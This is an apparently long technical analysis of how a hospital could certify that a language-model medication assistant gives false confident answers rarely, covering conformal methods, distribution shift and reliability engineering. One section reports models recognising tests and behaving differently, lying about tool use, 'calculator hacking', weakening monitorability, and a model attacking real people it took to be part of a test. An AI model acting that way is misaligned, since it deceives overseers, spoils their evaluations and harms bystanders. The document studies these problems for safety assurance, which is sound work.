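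The certificates the methods issued were reliable. None of the 80 exceeded its target on the test data, and over five random splits 1 of 409 did. Kotte attributes the low success rate mainly to base risks far above the targets. Base risk is only part of the explanation, because under the formula a high base risk makes abstention necessary but does not rule out a certificate. With a perfect score, a model with a base risk of 46% could still meet a 10% target by withholding 40% of its answers. Most of the scores were far from perfect. On the seven datasets other than structured records, three of the four general-purpose scores were often close to chance at telling good answers from bad ones. The best score, which measured agreement between repeated answers, reached an AUROC of at most 0.82 on those datasets. Combining the scores did not certify anything that a single score had not.

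The lowest target in the study, 5%, is 500 times the hospital's limit of 1 in 10,000, and the bounds may rank differently at that limit. Kotte's betting method starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by at most 1 + α/2 after each correct answer. At the hospital's limit, the stake reaches 20, the level required for 95% confidence, only after about 60,000 correct answers in a row. The exact binomial test requires half as many.

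### When the highest-scoring answers are wrong

All of these methods assume that a stricter threshold can make the released answers reliable enough, but confident errors can make this impossible. Suppose the assistant's error rate falls as the score rises but levels off at 0.2%, so that even among the highest-scoring answers, 1 in 500 is false. The error rate above any threshold is an average of the rates at the scores above it, so it can't fall below 0.2%, and no threshold can bring it down to 0.01%.

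A joint target hides this problem. The assistant can bring the joint rate down to 1 in 10,000 by answering just 5% of the questions, since 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.0001. It then answers 50,000 questions a year, about 100 of them falsely, and refers the other 950,000. The conformal guarantee holds, but each released answer is still 20 times as likely to be false as the hospital allows. Learn-then-test with the conditional rate would almost certainly return no threshold, which is more informative.

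The earlier experiments suggest that such a limit is realistic. Simhi and colleagues found that models made highly certain errors on questions they could answer correctly in another setting, and Hu and colleagues found a model whose average reported confidence was the same for right and wrong answers. A score based on agreement between answers, like that of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, gives the highest value to an outdated dose limit that the assistant repeats in all eleven answers. More calibration data would measure this problem more precisely but would not fix it.

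The hospital can look for this problem before it pays for a full calibration. If 1 in 500 of the highest-scoring answers is false, a check of 1,500 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one error and takes a pharmacist about 125 hours. Finding no errors would not certify the assistant. If the check finds several, adjusting the old threshold will not help, and the hospital needs a score that uses new information, such as one that compares each answer with the current drug database.

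### Guarantees for patient groups and question types

Even a 95% guarantee applies to the failure rate over all questions, and one group of patients can have a much higher rate. Suppose 5% of the assistant's confident answers concern patients with weak kidneys, and 1 in 1,000 of those answers is false. If the rate for everyone else is 1 in 20,000, the overall rate is about 1 in 10,300 and the assistant meets its target. But patients with weak kidneys face ten times the permitted rate, and the 40,000 answers about them contain about half of the year's 78 errors.

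*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in real answers. The researchers had a Mistral model write about inventions and landmarks, then filtered its claims with a single threshold for both subjects. The combined results met the target, but answers about inventions were correct more often than required and answers about landmarks less often. Their method uses part of the calibration data to predict how strict the threshold should be for each prompt, then calibrates the adjusted scores on the rest. This brought both subjects close to the target. The proven guarantee still covers only the average over all prompts, so the improvement for any one group depends on how good the predictions are.

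A separate threshold for each group gives each group its own guarantee, but every group then needs a full calibration set. With ten drug groups and a joint target of 1 in 10,000 in each, the average guarantee requires 99,990 questions in total. A 95% guarantee for each group taken separately requires 299,560.

Small groups are the hardest to calibrate. If 1% of questions concern rarely used drugs, the hospital would need about a year to collect the 9,999 such questions that even the average guarantee requires. It may be better to refer every question about these drugs to the pharmacist. This would add at most 10,000 referrals a year to the existing 200,000, and the hospital would no longer need a failure rate for a group it cannot test.

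## When deployment differs from the test

Every bound so far assumes that future questions come from the same distribution as the test questions. When the certified failure rate is very low, a small departure from this assumption is enough to void the bound. Take an assistant that is exactly at the hospital's limit of 1 false answer per 10,000 confident ones. A cancer unit opens, and 1% of the assistant's confident answers now concern its drugs. If 5% of those answers are false, the overall rate becomes

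0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0006

or about 1 in 1,700. The hospital now gets about 480 false answers a year instead of 80, although the assistant is as good as before on the other 99% of the answers.

A safety margin helps less than one might expect. An assistant with half the allowed failure rate still goes over the limit once 1 in 1,000 of its confident answers, or about two a day, concerns the new drugs.

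### Two bounds on the damage

Testers can limit the effect of a shift if they know something about its size. Among the questions that the assistant answers confidently, let P(x) be the probability of question x in the test, Q(x) its probability in use, and f(x) the chance that the answer is false. If f(x) stays the same, then

rate in use − rate in test = Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) · f(x)

In the worst case, the assistant always fails on questions that have become more common and never fails on the others. The sum then equals the total probability that those questions have gained. Statisticians call this quantity the total variation distance between P and Q, so

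rate in use ≤ rate in test + total variation distance

The cancer unit changes the mix of questions by a distance of 0.01, which gives a bound of about 1 in 99. The bound is this weak because it allows for every answer about the new drugs being false. For an assistant with a failure rate of 1 in 20,000, the bound guarantees the hospital's limit only if the distance is at most 0.00005, or 40 answers a year. Testers could hardly confirm a distance that small, because they would need a sample of about 60,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one question of a kind that makes up 1 in 20,000 of the total.

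The other bound uses the ratio between the two probabilities. If no question is more than W times as common in use as in the test, then Q(x) ≤ W · P(x) for every x. Multiplying both sides by f(x) and adding up gives

rate in use ≤ W × rate in test

This works much better when familiar questions change in frequency. In the earlier example, 1% of the confident answers were about rarely used drugs, and the overall failure rate was 1 in 8,300. The table compares a tripling of that share with the opening of the cancer unit.

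| Change | Rate before | Rate after | Bound from distance | Bound from ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare drugs go from 1% to 3% of answers | 1 in 8,300 | 1 in 3,100 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 2,800 |
| 1% of answers concern new drugs | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 99 | none |

The ratio bound fails for the new drugs because they had zero probability in the test, so no finite W exists. If a hospital expects familiar questions to become at most three times as common, it can test against a limit of 1 in 30,000, which requires about 89,900 confident answers with none false.

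Both bounds also depend on f(x) staying the same. If a regulator lowers a dose limit, staff may ask the same questions as before, but an assistant that repeats the old limit is now wrong. To cover such changes, P and Q would have to describe questions together with their correct answers.

### Reweighting old test results

If the mix of questions is the only thing that changes, which statisticians call covariate shift, testers who know the new mix can reuse their old results. They weight each test answer by Q(x)/P(x), the share of question x in the new mix divided by its share in the old one, and use importance sampling to estimate the new failure rate. If rare drugs go from 1% to 10% of the confident answers, a test answer about a rare drug gets a weight of 10, and one about a common drug gets a weight of about 0.91.

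Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

For the hospital's 29,956 test answers, this comes to about 16,500. If none of the answers was false, applying the rule of three to 16,500 would give an upper bound of 1 in 5,500, though that bound may not be reliable.

That bound would be wrong, because the test contains only about 300 answers about rare drugs, and 300 correct answers rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 100. If 1 in 100 answers about rare drugs is false, those drugs alone produce 1 false answer per 1,000 confident ones in the new mix. The ratio bound gives the same figure, since 10 times 1 in 10,000 is 1 in 1,000. The effective sample size is a fair guide when failures are unrelated to the weights, but here the failures probably cluster where the weights are largest.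 The hospital would do better to test more answers about rare drugs.

Weights can't help with the cancer drugs, because the test contains no answers about them. The only sign of this gap is that the correct weights average 0.99 instead of 1, and analysts often remove that sign by rescaling the weights to average exactly 1.

### Conformal methods for changing conditions

Ordinary conformal prediction gives every calibration case and the new case the same share, 1/(n + 1), when it sets the threshold. Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a known covariate shift by making the shares proportional to the weights. The new case gets

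w_new / (w₁ + … + wₙ + w_new)

The method must count this share as a possible error because the new case's score for the correct answer is not yet known. If the share exceeds the acceptable error rate α, no threshold is safe, and the assistant must refer the question.

At very low error rates, a question's weight can easily be too large for the assistant to answer. With 9,999 calibration questions and an α of 1 in 10,000, a question about a rare drug with a weight of 10 has about 1 in 1,000 of the total weight, which is ten times α. The assistant would need about 100,000 calibration questions before it could answer. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, and only if the weights are correct.

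Another method, which Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues call conformal prediction beyond exchangeability, works without knowledge of the shift. The user fixes the weights in advance, usually giving recent cases more. The guarantee then becomes

error rate ≤ α + Σ w̃ᵢ · dᵢ

Here w̃ᵢ is the share given to calibration case i, and dᵢ is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of the data before and after case i is swapped with the new case. If the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the ordinary guarantee holds. Like the first bound above, this one adds a distance to the rate. A weighted total of 0.01 raises the bound from 10% to only 11%, but it raises a bound of 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 99.

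Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, moves the threshold as results come in. Applied to a system that can abstain, the rule is

new threshold = old threshold + γ · (error − α)

where the error is 1 if the system has just released a false answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. A false answer raises the threshold a lot, and every other outcome lowers it slightly. After T questions, the threshold has moved by γ times the difference between the number of errors and αT. If the threshold never hits the end of its range, the observed joint rate must therefore lie within (range of the threshold)/(γT) of α, however the questions have changed.

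The rule requires someone to check every released answer, and its guarantee takes effect slowly. With scores between 0 and 1 and a step size of 0.01, the observed rate is sure to be within 1 in 10,000 of the target only after a million questions, which takes the hospital a year. The rule also controls only the average over the past, so a year that meets the target could still include a very bad month.

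### Kotte's transfer experiments

Kotte tested how well thresholds work when the questions change completely. Name-finding models were calibrated on news articles and then applied to social media posts or Wikipedia text. Question-answering models were calibrated on trivia and then applied to people's Google queries. For all 16 combinations of model and transfer, the target was a risk of at most 10% among released answers. The base risk on the new data was between 40% and 84%.

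A fixed threshold from the old data missed the target in 14 of the 16 runs. Adaptive conformal inference also missed it in 14 runs at each of seven step sizes between 0.001 and 0.1. In the few runs that met the target, the system released almost nothing.

The target was hard to meet because the base risks were so high. According to the formula for minimum abstention, any method has to withhold between a third and about four-fifths of the answers at these risks. At a step size of 0.01, half of the adaptive runs withheld about 10% or less, so they could not meet the target.

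As printed in the paper, the adaptive rule lowers the threshold after a false answer, which lets more answers through, while the usual rule raises it. A rule that moves the wrong way would be expected to produce the low abstention seen in the transfer runs. But the method did well in an earlier run with gradual shifts, missing the target in 1 of 25 configurations compared with 15 for a fixed threshold, so the code may differ from the printed formula. Reversing the direction probably would not have fixed the transfer runs, because the rule controls the joint rate, while Kotte's target was for the rate among released answers.

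Kotte then tried a monitor with full feedback, which receives the correctness of every answer, including those the system withheld. For each candidate threshold, the monitor keeps an upper confidence bound on the error rate of all past answers that scored above that threshold. It releases a new answer only if the answer's score clears a threshold whose bound is below the target error rate. On the 16 transfers, it never violated the target because it certified no threshold and withheld essentially every answer.

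Refusing was the correct result, because the accumulated evidence did not support a 10% error rate at any threshold. The alternatives released answers anyway, and in half of the adaptive runs the risk among the released answers was between 43% and 73%. A perfect confidence score would have allowed some releases, so the refusals partly reflect weak scores and a cautious bound. But on structured records, the monitor released 65% of one model's answers at the 10% target, and none was wrong. When Kotte relaxed the target to 40%, the monitor released 56% of another model's answers after the move from news to social media and still met that target.

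Kotte argues that no system that gets feedback only on the answers it releases can guarantee its error rate under arbitrary shift. In the proof, an adversary makes the first released answer false, which puts the observed error rate at 100%. However, the proof doesn't depend on the limited feedback. The same adversary would defeat a monitor with full feedback, because past results cannot guarantee anything about the next answer if questions can change without restriction.

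The practical case for full feedback is still strong, because the monitor can learn about a new kind of question before anyone relies on an answer to it. Pharmacists already answer the 200,000 referred questions, so they could compare the assistant's unreleased drafts with their own answers with little extra work. If the assistant refers all questions about the new cancer drugs at first, this comparison will show how often it would have been wrong. Getting feedback on the confident answers would take more work, because nobody routinely checks them.

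### Updates, tools and users

The system can change even when the questions stay the same. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured failure rates in ChatGPT conversations with successive versions of GPT-5. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, replies in which the model lied about its use of tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000, while replies in which it claimed to be doing work in the background fell from 16 to 8. An improvement in the average failure rate would therefore not reveal that an update had made one kind of failure three times as common.

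For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one version was in use than it did from one version to the next. Changes in users' questions may explain some of this, but OpenAI also changed the system prompt and made other adjustments during those periods, and the researchers could not separate the causes. This is one more reason for a certificate to cover the instructions and tools as well as the model.

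Users also adapt to the system. Suppose nurses discover that rewording a referred question sometimes gets a confident answer, and this works for 1% of the 200,000 referrals, adding 2,000 confident answers a year. In the earlier example, the assistant would get 5% of the referred questions wrong. If the same rate holds for the reworded ones, 100 of the added answers are false, and the overall error rate more than doubles, from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 4,500. Testing each question once cannot detect this, because the extra errors come from how staff react to a referral.

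A trial with real users would reveal some of these habits. But Jones and colleagues point out that beta-test data only partly close the gap between test and use, because the data do not account for changes over time.

### Testing on past traffic

The most direct way to make a test resemble actual use is to take the questions from actual use. Deployment simulation, a method that Williams and colleagues studied, does this for a new model before its release. The researchers sample recent conversations with the old model and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model writes the next reply, and a grader model checks it for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave in use. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, so anyone with access to the data can check the forecast.

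The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It leaves out business customers, conversations with attached files and use through OpenAI's programming interface, all of which would matter to a hospital. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before the release. They then improved the method. The published forecasts come from the improved method, and the researchers registered them after the release but before looking at the results.

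The method predicted the direction of large changes well. When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The researchers had also predicted that their method would beat the simple assumption that rates stay the same from one version to the next, but the results for GPT-5.4 did not support this. The method was closer than that assumption for 11 of the 20 types, but its average score was slightly worse.

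The results for dishonest or misleading replies show how uneven the forecasts were. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Misrepresented finished work | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Lies about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 2 | 35 |

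(In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search.)

The forecast predicted the threefold rise in lies about tools almost exactly. Its largest error was for calculator hacking, which was about 20 times as common as forecast. It also did poorly on fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty, where the hospital most needs accuracy because these behaviors are the closest to a confident error. For both, the old model's rate was a better predictor than the simulation. The simulation predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would halve, but it rose by a fifth. With an error of this size, the actual rate could exceed the hospital's limit even if the forecast was within it.

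To find where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer both old conversations with GPT-5.2 and new ones with GPT-5.4. Any difference between the two simulated rates must come from the change in what users wrote. Any difference between the simulated and actual rates on the new conversations must come from the simulation, for example because its tools behave differently from the live ones. The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. Without them, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

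This is encouraging because engineers can make a simulation more realistic. In a separate experiment with OpenAI's coding agent, one language model simulated the responses of the agent's tools, and another judged which of two sessions was real. The judge picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. The hospital could likewise connect the test version to a read-only copy of its drug database and patient records.

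If the hospital wanted to allow for the remaining factor of 2.5 in case staff change what they ask, it would have to test against a limit of 1 in 25,000, which takes about 74,900 correct confident answers. The factor comes from 20 kinds of misbehaviour in one general-purpose chatbot, so it illustrates how much testing such a margin takes but is not a safe allowance. Testing on the most recent questions should help, given how much the rates drifted within a single version.

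Past traffic has the same limits as any random sample. With about 700,000 graded replies, the researchers could rule out only new kinds of misbehaviour that occur more often than about 1 in 35,000, and even that assumes their audit finds every kind that appears at least ten times. Old conversations also leave out requests that users will make only because the new model can do more.

OpenAI reports that it has already used the method to inform deployment decisions. An outside certifier usually has no access to such logs, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026) asked in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* whether old public conversations could replace them. They used WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to release. The forecasts were useful for most kinds of misbehaviour, and 95% of them were within about a factor of 11 of the actual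 rate. Errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds that they associate with tool use, including fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty, as for the others. A certifier of the medication assistant would therefore need the hospital's own questions.

### Models that recognise tests

Even a perfect sample of questions gives a misleading result if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and models can often recognise one. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 full transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. In every group of conventional tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The clues were mostly in the format, such as exam-style questions.

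Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) studies the related problem of whether monitors can catch an AI agent that does something undesirable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that the institute's pre-release tests of models indicate that several of the properties such monitoring depends on are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

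Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 looks at whether awareness of being tested affects the model's behavior. Investigators examined the model's internal activity during simulated audits, and a judge model scored each transcript. In 43% of the transcripts, the judge linked the model's belief that it was being tested to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema, a writer on the forum LessWrong, objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the card gives almost no estimate of how the choices changed, or whether they changed for the better. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

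All of this evidence about changed behaviour, including OpenAI's statement that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests, concerns conduct such as deception, sabotage or breaking rules, not factual errors. A model can also mistake real people for part of a test, as a case from July 2026 shows. During a security test by the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in repeated simulations the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that such people were part of the test.

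It is unclear how far these findings apply to a medication assistant. Recognising a test can lead a model to follow a rule it would otherwise break, but it can't teach the model a dose it never learned. But the model could reason for longer, consult the drug database more often or refer more questions, and any of these would make its test results better than its performance in normal use. None of these studies measures whether models do this. In the study by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen or graded in about 1% of its answers on two question-answering tests, compared with 62% in tests for scheming. This is mildly reassuring, though a model may not write down everything that affects its answer.

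The hospital can reduce the risk by using real staff questions in their original wording and sending them through the normal interface. It can also compare referral rates between the test and normal use, since referrals are common while false answers are too rare to compare. With 5,000 questions from each, a gap of more than about 1.6 percentage points in the referral rate would be unlikely to arise by chance. If the assistant refers noticeably more questions in the test than on the wards, the test has measured a more cautious system than the one the staff are using.

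## Test limits, prior evidence and redundancy in reliability engineering

Engineers who certify software for aircraft and nuclear plants dealt with rare failures decades before language models existed. Their reliability targets were often too strict to confirm by testing, so they also drew on repair records, expert judgement and backup systems. The hospital can use the same kinds of evidence, but each depends on assumptions that are hard to check.

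### Ten billion hours of testing

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software that may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ during a 10-hour flight. If the failure rate is constant, the mean time to failure must be about 10/10⁻⁹, or 10¹⁰ hours. A single copy under test would take more than a million years, on average, to fail once. With 10,000 copies tested in parallel, the average wait is still 114 years. Showing with 95% confidence that the software meets the requirement would take about three times as long, with no failures during the test.

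The argument applies only to very strict targets. Butler and Finelli describe failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour as ultrareliable and rates above 10⁻³ as low reliability. The hospital's limit allows the medication assistant 80 false answers a year, or one every 110 hours, which is about 10⁻² per hour. This limit is loose by aircraft standards, which is why about 30,000 answers are enough to test the assistant.

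The paper also contains an exception that is easy to overlook. If testers need R seconds to test one input, and the system receives K inputs per hour in use, then the expected test time is

R · K · t / P

where t is the length of the mission in hours and P is the allowed probability of failure. A system that receives few inputs can fail more often per input and still meet the same limit. At 0.1 seconds per test, the flight target gives these times:

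| Inputs in use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

A language model needs only seconds per answer and developers can run many copies at once, so answering questions seems to fit the exception. But Butler and Finelli warn that testers must also decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. If a pharmacist needs five minutes to check each answer, the 16 days in the last row become 132 years of non-stop work.

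The medication assistant is not rarely used either, since it gives a confident answer every 39 seconds on average. One pharmacist working around the clock would need almost eight years to check a year's answers. The exception does help where a program can do the checking, as with dose calculations. At 0.1 seconds per answer, a program could check the 3 million correct answers needed for a limit of 1 in a million in about 83 hours.

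### Reliability growth

Developers usually fix the faults that testing reveals, so the failure rate falls as testing goes on. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this decline and uses it to predict the failure rate after the latest fix, without a fresh test of the final version.

Butler and Finelli extrapolated from one program's results in an earlier experiment. Its failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.00077 after the sixth, roughly along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. At 10 inputs per second, the flight target requires a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the line continues down to that target, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. For a system that receives one input a minute and runs a thousand times faster in testing, finding the last bug would still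 take 42 years.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the system less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

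Most growth models also assume that fixes work. Littlewood and Strigini object that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make a safety-critical system. The problem is probably more serious for language models. Correcting an entry in the hospital's drug database affects only questions about that drug, but retraining the model to correct one dose alters weights that it also uses for other answers, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

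### How far a clean record goes

Suppose an observer knows nothing about a system except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under one common way of representing such ignorance, Littlewood and Strigini calculate the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing as

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The observer should therefore give even odds that the system will run for the same length of time again without failing. An assistant that has given 30,000 correct answers in a row has about a 50% chance of getting the next 30,000 right, and a 3.6% chance of getting through the year's 800,000 confident answers without an error.

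A developer's record on other products adds surprisingly little evidence that a new one will be reliable. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer started with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that probability is 11/12, or 92%. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure the similarity of two pieces of software.

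They concluded that no method then available could validate ultra-high reliability in systems that depend on complex software. Society could refuse to use such a system, use it with limited confidence, or set a less strict requirement, at least at first. The last option is a political decision about acceptable risk, and they wanted people to discuss it as one.

This argument set no fixed limit on the reliability that testers can demonstrate. What they can show depends on the particular system, the evidence they can collect and what engineers know about similar systems, all of which change over time. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini replied to two misreadings of the argument, including the belief that it did set such a limit, often a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per use.

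Other readers used the argument to defend certification without numbers, saying that regulators were right to accept good engineering practice because nobody could demonstrate 10⁻⁹. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed because good practice does not guarantee a very low failure rate, and they found little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices help. They consider it useful for the public and the profession to know when a calculation shows weak grounds for confidence in a system. The hospital would make the equivalent mistake if it accepted the developer's list of safety procedures in place of a measured failure rate.

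### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors can still use prior knowledge if they state it carefully. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the assessor's beliefs about the failure rate before the test, and updates it with the test results. Few experts can defend a complete distribution, so Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), ask for only one statement, such as "I am 99% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 2,000". Many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

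An example by Salako and Zhao happens to fit the hospital's limit. Before the test, an assessor is 75% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. The worst prior puts all of the 75% at exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other 25% just above the limit of 1 in 10,000, because a system that barely misses the limit is the bad system most likely to pass. After n correct answers and no false ones, the confidence that the assistant meets the limit is

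0.75 · (1 − 0.00001)^n / [0.75 · (1 − 0.00001)^n + 0.25 · (1 − 0.0001)^n]

This reaches 95% after about 20,500 answers. The result depends heavily on the assessor's initial belief:

| Prior belief that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Correct answers needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 75% | 20,500 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 25% | 44,900 |

The zero-failure test needs 29,956 trials. The comparison is loose because the table's 95% is a degree of belief about this assistant, while the test's 95% is a confidence level. It still shows that a weak prior belief does not reduce the testing needed.

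The belief must also be about an error rate lower than the limit. If the assessor is only 75% sure that the error rate is no higher than the limit itself, the worst-case prior puts 75% of the probability exactly at the limit and 25% just above it. No test can distinguish those two rates, so the confidence stays at 75% however many correct answers the assistant gives.

Bishop and colleagues calculate a different quantity, the probability that the next use fails, which engineers can enter directly into a larger risk calculation. For the assessor who is 99% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 2,000, this probability is about 1 in 95 before any testing, because under the worst prior the remaining 1% is the chance that the system always fails. Just 50 correct results are enough to reduce it to about 1 in 1,750. More testing can never bring it below 1 in 2,000, because the assessor has not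 claimed a lower failure rate.

A supposedly neutral prior can be much more optimistic. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate how many successes an assessor must see to be 99% sure that the next 46 uses will succeed. With a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the assessor needs 4,602. They then keep only two facts from that prior, the probabilities that the rate is below 1 in a million and below 1 in 10,000, and assume the worst about everything else. The assessor then needs 46,861 successes. Most of the apparent reduction in testing under the uniform prior therefore came from details that an assessor would struggle to justify.

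### Possible perfection

Assessors can make a much stronger claim about a system that may have no faults. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) defines a perfect system as one that will never fail. A small, thoroughly analysed program might be perfect, and an assessor can assign a probability to this.

Confidence that a program is perfect has the greatest advantage over confidence in a low failure rate when the program is used for a long time. The medication assistant would need a failure rate of about 1 in 80 million to have a 99% chance of giving no false answers in a year of 800,000 answers. An assessor who is 99% sure that a program is perfect can give the same assurance for any number of uses. Bishop and colleagues show that even a small initial belief in perfection approaches certainty as failure-free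 uses accumulate, provided the tests represent real use and the oracle judges every output correctly.

This credit does not apply to a language model known to make mistakes. Salako and Zhao say the same of the software in driverless cars, because it relies on imperfect machine learning. The medication assistant would get about 1% of questions wrong if it answered everything, so its probability of perfection is zero. A release threshold can make its errors rarer, but is no reason to believe they never occur.

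A simple checker beside the model could still qualify. Zhao and colleagues describe a result by Littlewood and Rushby for a pair of systems in which the pair fails only if both members do. If system A has a known failure probability and system B is possibly perfect, then

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

This holds because a perfect B never fails, and the formula assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. An assessor who is unsure of the two numbers can multiply the two bounds and add the doubts about them. Suppose the hospital is 95% sure that at most 1 in 40,000 confident answers recommends an overdose. It also has a program that blocks doses above a fixed maximum, and is 95% sure that the program has at most a 1 in 50 chance of being imperfect. It can then be 90% sure that at most 1 confident answer in 2 million recommends an overdose and gets past the program. The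 program does not catch other errors, such as a wrong answer about whether two drugs can share a drip line, and its table of maximum doses has to be correct.

At Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant, a simpler hardware backup helped reduce the reliability required of the software that shuts down the reactor. According to Bishop and colleagues, the software was originally supposed to fail on at most 1 in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because the backup could support a stronger reliability claim. Extensive testing later supported the revised figure.

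### What one failure does

A single false answer can reduce confidence in a conservative claim to zero. Suppose an assessor is 75% sure that the assistant's failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. This claim sets no lower limit on the rate, so the assessor could be 75% sure that the assistant is perfect. In that worst case, one false answer rules out perfection and leaves only the 25% assigned to higher failure rates, and no later run of correct answers can restore confidence in the limit. Salako and Muhammad prove similar results for the chance of future success.

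The assessor can fix this by also treating it as certain that the failure rate is above some lower limit, so the worst prior can no longer put the 75% probability on a failure rate of zero. With a lower limit of 1 in 10 million and one false answer, the hospital needs about 87,600 answers for 95% confidence. With a limit of 1 in a billion, it needs about 134,000. The classical test that allows one failure needs about 47,400, so an assessor who expects some failures gains little from this prior.

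### Doubts about the test

A very long run of trials without a failure may also mean that the test is flawed. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the result of each trial depend on the one before. In the extreme case, a system that succeeds on the first trial succeeds on all of them. A system with a failure rate just above 1 in 10,000 then has almost a 99.99% chance of passing, however long the test.

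Suppose the assessor in the earlier example assigns 1% of the initial belief to this possibility, leaving 24% for an assistant that just misses the limit on independent trials:

| Correct answers in a row | Confidence that the assistant meets the limit |
|---|---|
| 20,500 | 94% |
| 55,000 | 97.5% |
| 300,000 | 79% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% |

Confidence rises at first because a clean record is evidence that the assistant is not an ordinary bad one. It later falls because even an assistant that fails once in 100,000 answers should have failed by then. A better explanation for the record is that the test cannot reveal failures, perhaps because the questions are too easy or the oracle misses errors. Confidence would not fall in this way if the system might be perfect, since perfection would also explain an endless clean record.

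The fall in confidence depends on the worst prior, which rules out rates between zero and 1 in 100,000. An assessor who could justify believing in rates within that range would lose confidence more slowly. If the assistant seems to do far better than expected, the hospital should check the test by planting known errors before it accepts the result.

### Replacing a system with a better one

When a developer updates the assistant, the hospital would like to reuse the old version's record. Salako and Zhao describe a method by Littlewood and colleagues for cases where an assessor believes a new system is no worse than its predecessor. The method combines the old system's record with the assessor's confidence in that belief.

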